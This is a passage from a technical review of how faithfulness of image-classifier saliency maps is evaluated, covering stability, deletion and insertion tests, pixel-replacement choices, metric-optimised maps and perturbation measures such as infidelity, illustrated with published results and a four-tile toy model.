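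Bansal and colleagues also found that averages over a dataset hide much of this instability. Changing LIME's seed alters individual maps, but the effects on additive test scores largely cancel out over many images. Changing the number of superpixels shifted the average score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For optimised masks, changing the number of steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed, and changing the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect. A stable benchmark average therefore does not guarantee that a second run would give the same explanation for one patient's scan.

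Optimised masks were more stable for adversarially trained classifiers, with similarities of about 0.95 between masks from different random starts. Occlusion and LIME were not consistently more stable. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects against small changes to pixels but not against the removal of whole patches.

### Speed and quality

*DECAF* (You, 2026) compared several methods on three networks. One test removed each of 16 patches from ImageNet photographs and ranked the patches by their effect. The other replaced parts of birds in FunnyBirds, a set of artificial images. A map's quality is its rank correlation with the measured effects. The paper's own method, also called DECAF, reveals the original image and an altered one step by step and tracks the difference between their scores.

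| Method | ImageNet | FunnyBirds | Milliseconds per image | Peak memory, GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 32 steps | 0.242 | 0.271 | 28.7 | 50.4 |
| RISE, 512 masks | 0.179 | 0.302 | 216.6 | 14.4 |
| Sampled Shapley values, 512 runs | 0.447 | 0.299 | 216.4 | 14.4 |
| DECAF, nine stages | 0.379 | 0.406 | 65.9 | 11.2 |

The Shapley values lead on ImageNet partly because they are computed from the same patch removals that define the right answer. On FunnyBirds, where the test alters the image differently, they beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.028 and take over seven times as long. RISE was run with far fewer masks than Petsiuk and colleagues recommend, so its result is for a version of the method that uses less compute.

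The ImageNet test also treats the effect of removing each part alone as the correct answer. In the four-tile model, those effects are 0.3 for a and b and 0 for c and d. Integrated Gradients would get a correlation of 0.94 instead of 1 because it ranks c above d, even though c affects the score whenever a or b is missing.

Methods that hide parts of the image need only the classifier's scores, so each run takes less time and memory than a gradient step. A forward pass took about 0.4 milliseconds here, while a step of Integrated Gradients took about 0.9 and had to store values from every layer. Gradients are still faster overall because a few dozen steps cover every pixel. Hiding regions makes more sense when the classifier's internals are unavailable, or when the user wants to test a few specific regions directly, alone and in combination.

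## Subtractive and additive tests: removing the highlighted pixels, or showing only them

The subtractive and additive tests also hide parts of an image, but they do so to test a map that another method has produced. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) calls them the most popular measures of faithfulness and shows how much their results depend on what replaces a removed pixel.

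### Computing the two areas

Both tests first rank the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest. The subtractive test overwrites the top batch of pixels in the original image with a replacement value such as black, runs the classifier and records the class score. It repeats these steps with each following batch until none of the original image is left. The additive test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, or from a blurred copy, and restores the original pixels in the same order.

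Each test gives a curve of the class score against the share of pixels changed. With n equal batches and recorded scores $h_0, \dots, h_n$, the trapezoid rule gives the area under the curve:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0}{2}+h_1+\dots+h_{n-1}+\frac{h_n}{2}\right)$$

A faithful map should have a small subtractive area and a large additive one. In the four-tile model, with hidden tiles as the replacement, the best and worst orders give:

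| Order | Test | Score at the start and after each tile | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | Subtractive | 1, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.325 |
| | Additive | 0, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.775 |
| d, c, b, a | Subtractive | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.775 |
| | Additive | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1 | 0.325 |

Reversing the order swaps the two areas, because removing tiles in one order produces the same images as restoring them in the opposite order. Over all 24 possible orders, both areas average 0.573, which is therefore the expected score of a random ranking. A useful map has to score below 0.573 on the subtractive test and above it on the additive one.

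*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) points out that the areas depend only on the order of the pixels. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and RISE gave tile a the values 0.024, 0.462 and 0.825, but all three ranked a and b above c, and c above d, so their areas were identical. A blank gradient map has no order, so its area depends on how the software breaks ties. Gomez and colleagues rescaled the values of one map of a bird until the highlight shrank to a few points. The map looked quite different, but its area was the same. These tests can therefore support a claim about which pixels matter more, but not a claim about how much more they matter.

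### From flipped digits to photographs

The subtractive test began with black-and-white digits. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes this early version, called pixel flipping, which changed the pixels of MNIST digits in the order of a map's scores. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, most relevant square first, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the random colours, and used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Their measure is the average drop in score over the steps:

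$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k squares, L is the number of squares replaced, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A high value is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that the area of the drop is the original score minus the subtractive area, so measuring the drop is equivalent to measuring the remaining score.

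Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, deconvnet maps and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers while keeping its total constant. Relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to develop, did best on all three datasets. On one dataset, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suspected that the classifier's gradients were unreliable on that dataset, because its photographs came from a different collection than the training images.

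Prompted by the deletion game of Fong and Vedaldi, Petsiuk and colleagues extended the subtractive test in 2018 and added the additive test. They removed the whole image instead of the first 15.7%. They started the additive test from a blurred image, because restoring pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp outlines that can mislead the classifier. For example, an oval patch of restored pixels might look like a balloon. In the subtractive test they set the removed pixels to zero instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

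On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on the subtractive test and 0.727 on the additive one. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and occlusion scored 0.142 and 0.662. Petsiuk and colleagues dropped the random order from the comparison, so we can rank the methods by these scores but can't tell how far any of them was from chance.

### Enough to restore, enough to destroy

The two tests can disagree even when the replacement works as intended. Suppose the score is max(a, b), so either tile alone produces the full score of 1.

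| Order | Subtractive scores | Area | Additive scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| a, c, d, b | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Random, on average | | 0.708 | | 0.708 |

Showing either a or b restores the score, but both must be removed before it disappears. The order a, c, d, b ranks b below two irrelevant tiles, yet it gets the best possible additive area and the worst possible subtractive area. If the score is a × b instead, removing either a or b eliminates it and restoring it requires both, so the same order gets the best subtractive area and the worst additive one.

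The additive test measures how many pixels must be restored to produce the score, and the subtractive test measures how many must be removed before the remaining pixels no longer produce it. Both tests are needed because photographs usually contain redundant evidence, such as two eyes or four wheels. A map that highlights one wheel could do very well on the additive test and badly on the subtractive one.

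The shape of the highlight also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that its own method scored better on the subtractive test when its maps were sharp, and better on the additive test when they were spread out. It prefers the subtractive test because that test starts from the original image, while the additive test starts from a black one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives the same reason, and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. This is a fair reason to trust the subtractive test more, but the additive test isn't redundant, as the example with max(a, b) shows.

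### When the altered image is the problem

A photograph with a blacked-out region is unlike the images the classifier was trained on (it is out-of-distribution), and its score may fall for that reason alone. The score can also rise if the region happens to resemble something. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which ResNet-50 assigned partly masked photographs to plausible but wrong classes. Researchers call this effect missingness bias.

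Gomez and colleagues looked for the shift inside a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds. They plotted the network's internal representations of 100 images at each stage of the two tests in two dimensions, alongside those of 500 unaltered images. The representations were already far from the unaltered ones when 40% of the pixels were masked. Those of blurred images seemed to stay closer. Distances in such a plot are only a rough guide, because the projection reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

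Picard and colleagues measured the shift directly, as the distance from each altered image to its nearest neighbour among the training images, using the network's own features. On average, about 80% of the additive score came from images far from the training data, while most of the subtractive score came from images close to it. They also found that the additive test ranked methods in much the same order whatever replaced the hidden pixels. They attribute this consistency to a weakness of the test, which starts with an image so unlike the training data that it mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble that data.

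### What to put in place of a pixel

| Replacement | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Simple, and removes all detail | Creates sharp edges, and leaves black objects unchanged |
| Mean colour | Less extreme than black | Still a flat patch with edges |
| Blur | Few hard edges | Leaves coarse shapes and colours |
| Infilled patch | Looks natural | Can put the evidence back |
| Attention masking or dropped patches | Needs no replacement colour | Works only in transformers, one patch at a time |

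Papers often describe the replacement value as "zero", which can mean either black or the mean colour. It means the mean colour if the software subtracts that colour from its inputs.

How much detail a blur removes depends on its width. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses blur for both tests, averages over a window about a tenth as wide as the image, or 23 pixels for a 224-pixel photograph. A blur this wide erases fur and lettering but probably leaves the outline of a large dog.

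Filling the removed region with a patch generated to match its surroundings avoids the problem of strange images, but the generator can put back the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, and the test removes it. The generator then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the classifier's score stays high and the faithful map fails the test.

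Even in a linear model, the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, so the best removal order follows that product, which is what Integrated Gradients computes with a black baseline. Adding random noise with a fixed average changes the score in proportion to the weight alone, so the best order follows the gradient. Strictly, the noise in the proof by Picard and colleagues only brightens pixels, so the order has to start with the most negative weights. Neither test is wrong, but zeroing pixels suits maps of contribution, while adding noise suits maps of sensitivity.

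Picard and colleagues ran the subtractive test on more than 15 saliency methods, using ResNet-50, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 ways of replacing the removed pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one replacement to another. No replacement both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data, and those that removed more information also moved the images further from that data. With most of the replacements, the network still made a confident prediction when the whole image had been replaced.

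They propose an image optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all zero. It offered a better compromise than the others, but it has to be computed separately for each network. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on altered images, but this creates other problems.

Vision transformers allow something closer to real removal because they can process an image with some of its patches left out, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends. Attention masking has a similar effect, since it blocks the exchange of information between the removed patches and the rest of the network. A convolutional network, by contrast, slides its filters over the whole grid, so it needs a value in every position. Dropping patches is still not perfectly neutral, because a transformer trained only on complete images has not learned to handle gaps, and the shape of a gap can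 reveal the outline of the missing object.

### Four replacements on the same breast scans

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, published in September 2026, shows how the choice of replacement affects a subtractive test on medical images. They applied seven saliency methods to a transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, using 116 test scans. They ran the subtractive test on the five methods that produce a separate map for each class, with four replacements: black (−10), white (+10), the lowest intensity in the scan itself, and attention masking. The scans were standardised, and the black and white values lay outside the range of every scan in the test set.

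| Subtractive area (lower is better) | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gap between random and best | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

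The table leaves out the fifth method, GMAR, because the paper gives two different areas for it under attention masking, 0.412 and about 0.445.

With black patches, the best map beat a random order by only 0.009, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The gap was small because the random order also did very well. A few black patches anywhere in the scan were apparently enough to wreck the prediction. If a three-class model gives the same output for every damaged scan, its probabilities average one third over the classes, and 0.355 is not far above that. The test could therefore barely distinguish good maps from bad ones, and its result doesn't show that the maps are hardly better than chance. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random with black patches, but 0.095 better than random with attention masking.

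A useful test must produce a wide spread of scores across methods, but a wide spread does not prove that the removed pixels were replaced in the right way. In the linear model, zeroing and noise can both separate the methods clearly and still favour opposite ones. The argument for attention masking is that it adds no artificial colours, and the wider spread is consistent with those colours having hidden differences between the methods.

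In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the choice of replacement changed the methods' distance from random far more than their order. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM led under all four replacements, never more than 0.010 apart, and HiResCAM was always behind Grad-SAM. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement.

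In the additive test with attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and the random order 0.505. The random order's additive score should match its subtractive area, which was 0.512, because both tests used the same replacement and so drew on the same kinds of half-hidden scans. Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from explaining a specific class. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes, its subtractive area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, while a map of the last layer's attention, which ignores the class, scored 0.407. It is therefore unfair to compare a map that ignores the class with one made for a specific class.

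### Tiny changes instead of holes

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) avoid creating strange images by changing every pixel value by just 1, on the scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Then they undo the changes in the order in which the map ranks the pixels and measure how fast the probability recovers.

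They also ran two controls that ignore the model, a random map and an edge detector, on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. With 14 attribution methods in the comparison, the random map should come last. It came last in all 15 combinations in their own test, in 12 in the additive test with blur, and in only 2 in the subtractive test with black. The random map's subtractive area averaged 0.302, better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. This is strong evidence against the subtractive test with black pixels.

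This is weaker evidence for the replacement test. To a first approximation, undoing the attack's change at one pixel recovers an amount proportional to the size of the gradient there, so ranking pixels by the absolute gradient is close to optimal. As this would predict, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient came first and second. The test measures sensitivity and gives little information about contribution. In the full four-tile image the gradient is zero, so the attack would have no effect, and Nieradzik and colleagues allow such images to be skipped.

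Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, copy pixels from a similarly attacked image into the original. With this replacement, Smooth Grad-CAM++ ranked as the most faithful method on photographs and brain scans, whereas Grad-CAM ranked first with either zeroing or interpolation from neighbouring pixels. To check a replacement for bias, they compare removing a random map's top pixels with removing its bottom ones. But both sets are random, so the average difference is zero for every replacement, biased or not. Comparing a random map with a real one, as in the breast study, is more informative.

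### Maps optimised for the test

If faithfulness is measured by an area, one can search for the map with the best area. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, did this for the additive test. For each image, they optimised nested masks, each keeping a different share of the pixels, to maximise the class logit, then averaged the masks into one map. To check whether the logit still depended on the same evidence as before, they switched off the channels in a late layer that mattered most to the original prediction and measured what share of the additive area remained.

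| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Additive area (higher is better) | Subtractive area (lower is better) | Share surviving (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised without limits | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| Optimised with limits on the activations | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 | not in the main comparison |
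| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | not in the main comparison |

The unlimited search produced by far the best additive area and the worst subtractive one. Its maps were scattered fragments, and switching off the channels behind the original prediction still left 82% of the additive area. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing for any method. The optimised masks were evidently raising the class score through other channels.

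A second check replaced the photograph with a completely black image. The search still found masks that made ResNet-50 predict the requested class in 97.1% of cases. The black image contained no evidence for the class, so the pattern of the mask itself must have produced the prediction. Preventing the search from activating units that had been inactive for the original image cut the rate to 0.1%, and the limited search still gave a better additive area than any standard method. The check on channels has its own weakness, since switching them off also puts the network in an unusual state. A version for transformers did not separate the maps made by the unlimited search from some standard ones.

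Integrated Gradients has the best subtractive area in the table and the worst additive area. Its grainy maps are a likely reason. Removing the highlighted pixels scatters black dots that spoil texture all over the image, while restoring them on a black canvas gives scattered dots that don't form anything recognisable. If so, part of its subtractive area of 0.065 reflects the pattern of the damage rather than the quality of the ranking.

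In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce the maps. It takes the classifier's internal activations and ranks the pixels. In each training step, the program keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and rewards the second network if the classifier still predicts the original class. After training, producing a map takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

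| Additive minus subtractive area (higher is better) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained map | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.395 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.532 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.313 |

The trained maps ranked first on three networks and fifth on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues suggest that the second network sometimes produces a wrong map because, unlike RISE, it never tests the map on the image being explained.

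They treat the two areas as mirror images when the replacement is the same. This follows from their formula, which always keeps the top-ranked pixels, but it does not hold for the usual subtractive test, which removes them. For max(a, b), the order a, c, d, b satisfies their training goal perfectly but fails the subtractive test. The training therefore optimises the additive test on three backgrounds.

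Some evidence suggests that these maps do more than exploit the test. A version trained only with noise, which the evaluation doesn't use, scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three replacements. A single network also has to produce the maps for every image, which leaves less freedom to find a trick for each photograph. But the advantage over RISE on ConvNeXt shrank from 0.199 to 0.063 when the evaluation used blur instead of zeros. Nobody has yet reported running the black-image and channel checks that caught the unlimited search on these maps.

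So a better area is evidence of a more faithful map only if the map was not built or tuned to improve that area. If it was, the area shows that the optimisation worked, and faithfulness has to be established with tests that the optimisation did not use. The problem is worse in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), which trains the classifier itself to improve these scores, so the areas are measured on a different model from the original.

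### Controls and settings to report

A saliency map should at least beat a random ranking, and established methods can fail to. In the Sobol-based study, which used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, occlusion had a lower additive area than a random order in three of four sets of results. A map should also beat an edge detector, since an edge detector can itself beat a random map. In the experiments of Nieradzik and colleagues, the edge detector averaged 0.564 on the additive test with blur, and the random map averaged 0.528.

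Researchers should run the test with several replacements and report the classifier's score on the fully replaced image for each. If that image gets a confident prediction, the replacement itself contains evidence for a class. Areas under the curve from different papers are not comparable without these details. For RISE on ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image and got an additive area of 0.727, while Zhang and McMillan started from a black image and got 0.480.

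Smaller steps take more computation because each step requires a run of the classifier. Changing one pixel at a time in a 224-by-224 image takes 50,176 runs per map, while the 5% steps of Poolpol and colleagues take 20. With few steps, the result also depends on how the scores are combined. For the best order in the four-tile model, a plain average of the four additive scores after the start gives 0.9, while the trapezoid rule gives 0.775. With 20 steps the discrepancy can still reach 0.025, almost three times the gap between random and best for black patches in the breast study. It shifts every method equally, so it affects comparisons between studies but not within one study.

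Some studies change only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which can alter the result. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 over the whole breast scan, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30%, with 0.110 against 0.117.

A paper should also state whether the class score is a logit or a probability. Suppose a two-class classifier's logit for "dog" is 6 higher than its logit for "cat", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.998. If removing pixels halves that lead, the probability falls only to 0.953, so the most important step of the test barely shows on the curve. The probability of "dog" can also rise when the removed pixels were evidence for "cat". Logits avoid both effects, but they have no fixed range, so a few images with very large logits can dominate an average unless the researchers rescale each curve first.

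## Perturbation tests: does the map predict how the score changes?

The subtractive and additive tests use only a map's ranking of the pixels. But a map of contributions also gives each pixel a number, which people read as a prediction. If Integrated Gradients assigns 0.46 to tile a, hiding that tile should lower the score by about 0.46. Perturbation tests alter many sets of pixels and compare each change in the score with the change the map predicts.

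### Three measures of prediction

Let S be a set of pixels and r the replacement value. The actual drop in the class score f and the drop that a map φ predicts are

$$\Delta(S)=f(x)-f(x_{S\to r}),\qquad P(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i$$

Ancona and colleagues define a method as satisfying sensitivity-n if P(S) equals Δ(S) for every set of n pixels. If n is the total number of pixels and the replacement is the baseline, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. If n is 1, each pixel's value must equal the drop in score from replacing that pixel alone, as in occlusion. They prove that none of the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfies the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. This is because one number per pixel cannot describe how pixels interact. To measure how close a method comes to satisfying the property, they draw 100 random sets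 of n pixels and compute the correlation between predicted and actual drops.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is nearly the same calculation:

$$\text{FC}_n=\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\big(P(S),\,\Delta(S)\big)$$

Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero and vary n, whereas Bhatt and colleagues allow any replacement value and fix n.

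Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the mean squared error instead and call it infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\varphi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

I is a random array giving the amount subtracted from each pixel, so it can represent noise as well as removal. The map must then give the change in score per unit of pixel change, as a gradient does. If the map gives contributions instead, the bracket becomes P(S) − Δ(S). Lower infidelity means that the map predicts the score changes more accurately.

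Correlation is a less strict test than infidelity. It stays the same if every value in the map doubles or, when all the sets have the same size, if every value rises by the same amount. RISE gives tile d a value of 0.588, although hiding d doesn't change the score. Over the four single tiles, RISE's values still have a correlation of 0.993 with the actual drops, slightly higher than the 0.992 for Integrated Gradients. But RISE's infidelity is 0.32, compared with 0.015 for Integrated Gradients.

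Published infidelity figures can hide errors of scale too. Yeh and colleagues multiply each map by whatever constant gives it the lowest infidelity before reporting it. Their figures therefore reflect whether a map's values are in the right proportion to each other, but not whether they are the right size.

### Which tiles to hide

Hiding tile a from the full four-tile image lowers the score by 0.3, and hiding a and b lowers it by 0.9. Integrated Gradients predicts 0.4615 and 0.923, while occlusion predicts 0.3 and 0.6. Over these two perturbations, the mean squared error is 0.013 for Integrated Gradients and 0.045 for occlusion. Yet occlusion is exact on single tiles, because it measured those drops in the first place. The winner depends on which sets the test draws:

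| Hidden tiles | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| a alone; a and b | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Each single tile | 0.015 | 0 |
| Every pair | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Every set of three | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| All four | 0 | 0.160 |

Rescaling changes the result again. When each map is multiplied by its best constant, both predict 0.42 for a alone and 0.84 for a and b together, so they tie at 0.009. Over all six pairs the order reverses, with 0.0050 for occlusion and 0.0067 for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion's values were too small, but their proportions fit the pairs slightly better than those of Integrated Gradients.

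Ancona and colleagues saw the same dependence on set size in real networks. Occlusion had the highest correlation for small sets, but this fell steadily as the sets grew, and they recommend Integrated Gradients for larger sets. In one example, where a network recognised a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit and occlusion did not. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that the pixels in the middle matter little individually but a good deal together.

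Correlations on photographs can be much lower than in the four-tile model. Bykov and colleagues found correlations near zero on ImageNet, probably partly because their test removed scattered pixels. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses little information, and they remove whole squares instead.

### The best map changes with the perturbations

Because infidelity is a squared error, finding the map that minimises it is a linear regression of the score drop on the perturbation. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

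$$\mathbb{E}[II^T]\,\varphi^*=\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

If the matrix on the left is invertible, each distribution of perturbations has exactly one best map. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values are each the best map for some distribution. By Stein's lemma, SmoothGrad is the best map for normal noise on every pixel. For the full four-tile image, the best maps are:

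| Perturbation | Best map | a and b, each | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny change to one tile | Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise of 0.2 on every tile | SmoothGrad | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Hide one tile | Occlusion | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide two tiles | No standard method | 0.417 | 0.017 | −0.083 |
| Hide three tiles | No standard method | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hide random sets, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0 |
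| Hide all four tiles | Any map that adds up to 1 | | | |

The model ignores tile d, yet the best map for pairs gives it −0.083. To account for the large drop when a and b disappear together, the regression raises both their values to 0.417. That value is too high when the test hides a with d, and the negative value for d partly corrects the error. So a map can have the lowest possible infidelity and still be wrong about which tiles the model uses. In the last row, even a map that gives d a value of 1 and every other tile 0 has an infidelity of zero, because hiding everything tests only the total of the map's values.

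It therefore makes no sense to call a map the most faithful without naming the perturbations. Results from correlation tests also depend on the perturbations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* considers explanations that consist of a fixed number of features, and correlates the score drop with the share of those features that a perturbation replaces. If the test uses the Shapley weights to sample which sets of features to replace, the explanation with the largest Shapley values always gets the highest correlation.

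This makes some experimental results less impressive than they look. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues computed the map that minimizes infidelity when squares are removed, and reported an infidelity of 0.04, against 0.15 or more for the other methods. But they tested every map on the same kind of squares, so their own map was bound to do well. When they drew perturbations with the Shapley weights instead, Shapley values had the lowest infidelity.

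They also ran a study with 16 people. Each image showed a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and participants had to infer from a map which half the classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, where guessing would give 50%. However, the perturbations used to produce the map that minimised infidelity removed the same two halves that participants had to choose between. The study is therefore good evidence for matching the perturbation to the question, but much weaker evidence that low infidelity helps people when nobody knows in advance which regions to compare.

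Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to start from the question therefore also applies to choosing a perturbation. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses a lesion should hide regions about the size of the lesion.

### Perturbing only the top-ranked or the remaining pixels

A related pair of tests goes back to using only the ranking. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software framework for comparing explanation methods, include the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU). If $T_k$ is the set of the k top-ranked features, then

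$$\text{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_{T_k})\big|,\qquad \text{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_{\text{rest}})\big|$$

where the random noise ε affects only the features in the subscript. A good map has a high PGI and a low PGU, and the reported figure is the area under each as k varies. Unlike the subtractive test, these measures count a rise in the score as much as a fall. The first release of OpenXAI covered only tabular data, but the formulas apply equally to pixels.

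The test's result depends heavily on the amount of noise. If a map ranks a and b first in the full four-tile image, noise of 0.5 on those two tiles changes the score by 0.06 on average. Noise of 0.1 changes it by only 0.000004, because the sum almost never falls below the cap. A map that wrongly ranks c and d first has a PGI of almost zero at both noise levels, so the test barely separates the two maps at 0.1.

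*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) criticises PGI using a model that outputs 1 if its first input is positive and 0 otherwise. Noise on the second input never changes the output, and noise on a positive first input changes it only when the noise is large enough to push that input below zero. Adding more noise doesn't fully solve the problem, since the paper finds PGI unstable even when the perturbations are wide.

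### Stability is a separate property

Some tests alter the image slightly and measure how much the map changes. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity, a measure of instability, as

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\varphi(y)-\varphi(x)\rVert$$

where φ(y) is the map for a nearby image y. They estimate it from 50 random images within the radius r, so the true maximum may be higher.

A map that is the same for every image has zero instability but explains nothing. Conversely, the map with the lowest infidelity in Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet comparison was the least stable, with an instability of 1.33, while the others ranged from 0.41 to 1.16.

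Bhatt and colleagues compare an image only with neighbours for which the model gives the same output. This is fairer, since a map should change when the prediction does, but equal outputs can have different causes. The four-tile model gives 0.7 when only tiles a and c are visible and also when only b and c are. The same map for both images would be wrong about at least one of them.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues show that both measures can be misleading when used to compare networks. They replaced the last layer of an Inception network with random weights. Averaged over ten images, the instability of Integrated Gradients stayed at 0.289, while its infidelity fell from 2.84 to 0.06. Taken at face value, this means the maps became over 40 times as faithful after the output layer lost everything it had learned. Part of the problem is that infidelity has the units of the score squared, so it can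 fall simply because the score varies less. Another part is that their perturbation replaced the whole image with the baseline. By completeness, exact Integrated Gradients should have an infidelity of zero for this perturbation, so their figures mostly reflect the error in approximating the integral, rather than how the maps divide credit among pixels.

### When smoothing improves both

Averaging a map over noisy copies of the image makes the map more stable, and Yeh and colleagues found that this can also lower its infidelity. They averaged over 200 copies, with noise of up to 0.2 in each pixel value, and reported means over 50 images. Each cell in the table gives the values before and after smoothing, and lower values are better.

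| Dataset and map | Instability | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients without the input multiplier | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation times input | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

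Across all the maps and datasets, 22 of 24 results improved and two stayed the same. The large improvements in infidelity were on MNIST. On ImageNet, smoothing made the maps much more stable but hardly changed how well they predicted changes in the score.

More smoothing does not always lower infidelity. In a test on MNIST, widening the noise from 0.1 to 2.0 first lowered infidelity and then raised it, while the maps kept getting more stable.

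Whether smoothing helps also depends on the size of the perturbation. For the rippled score x + 0.1 sin(50x), lowering x from 0 to −0.5 lowers the score by 0.487. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 predicts a drop of 0.5, while the gradient predicts a drop of 3. Lowering x from 0 to −0.01 lowers the score by 0.058, and here the gradient's prediction of 0.06 is much closer than SmoothGrad's 0.01.

Yeh and colleagues also prove a bound. The infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

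$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

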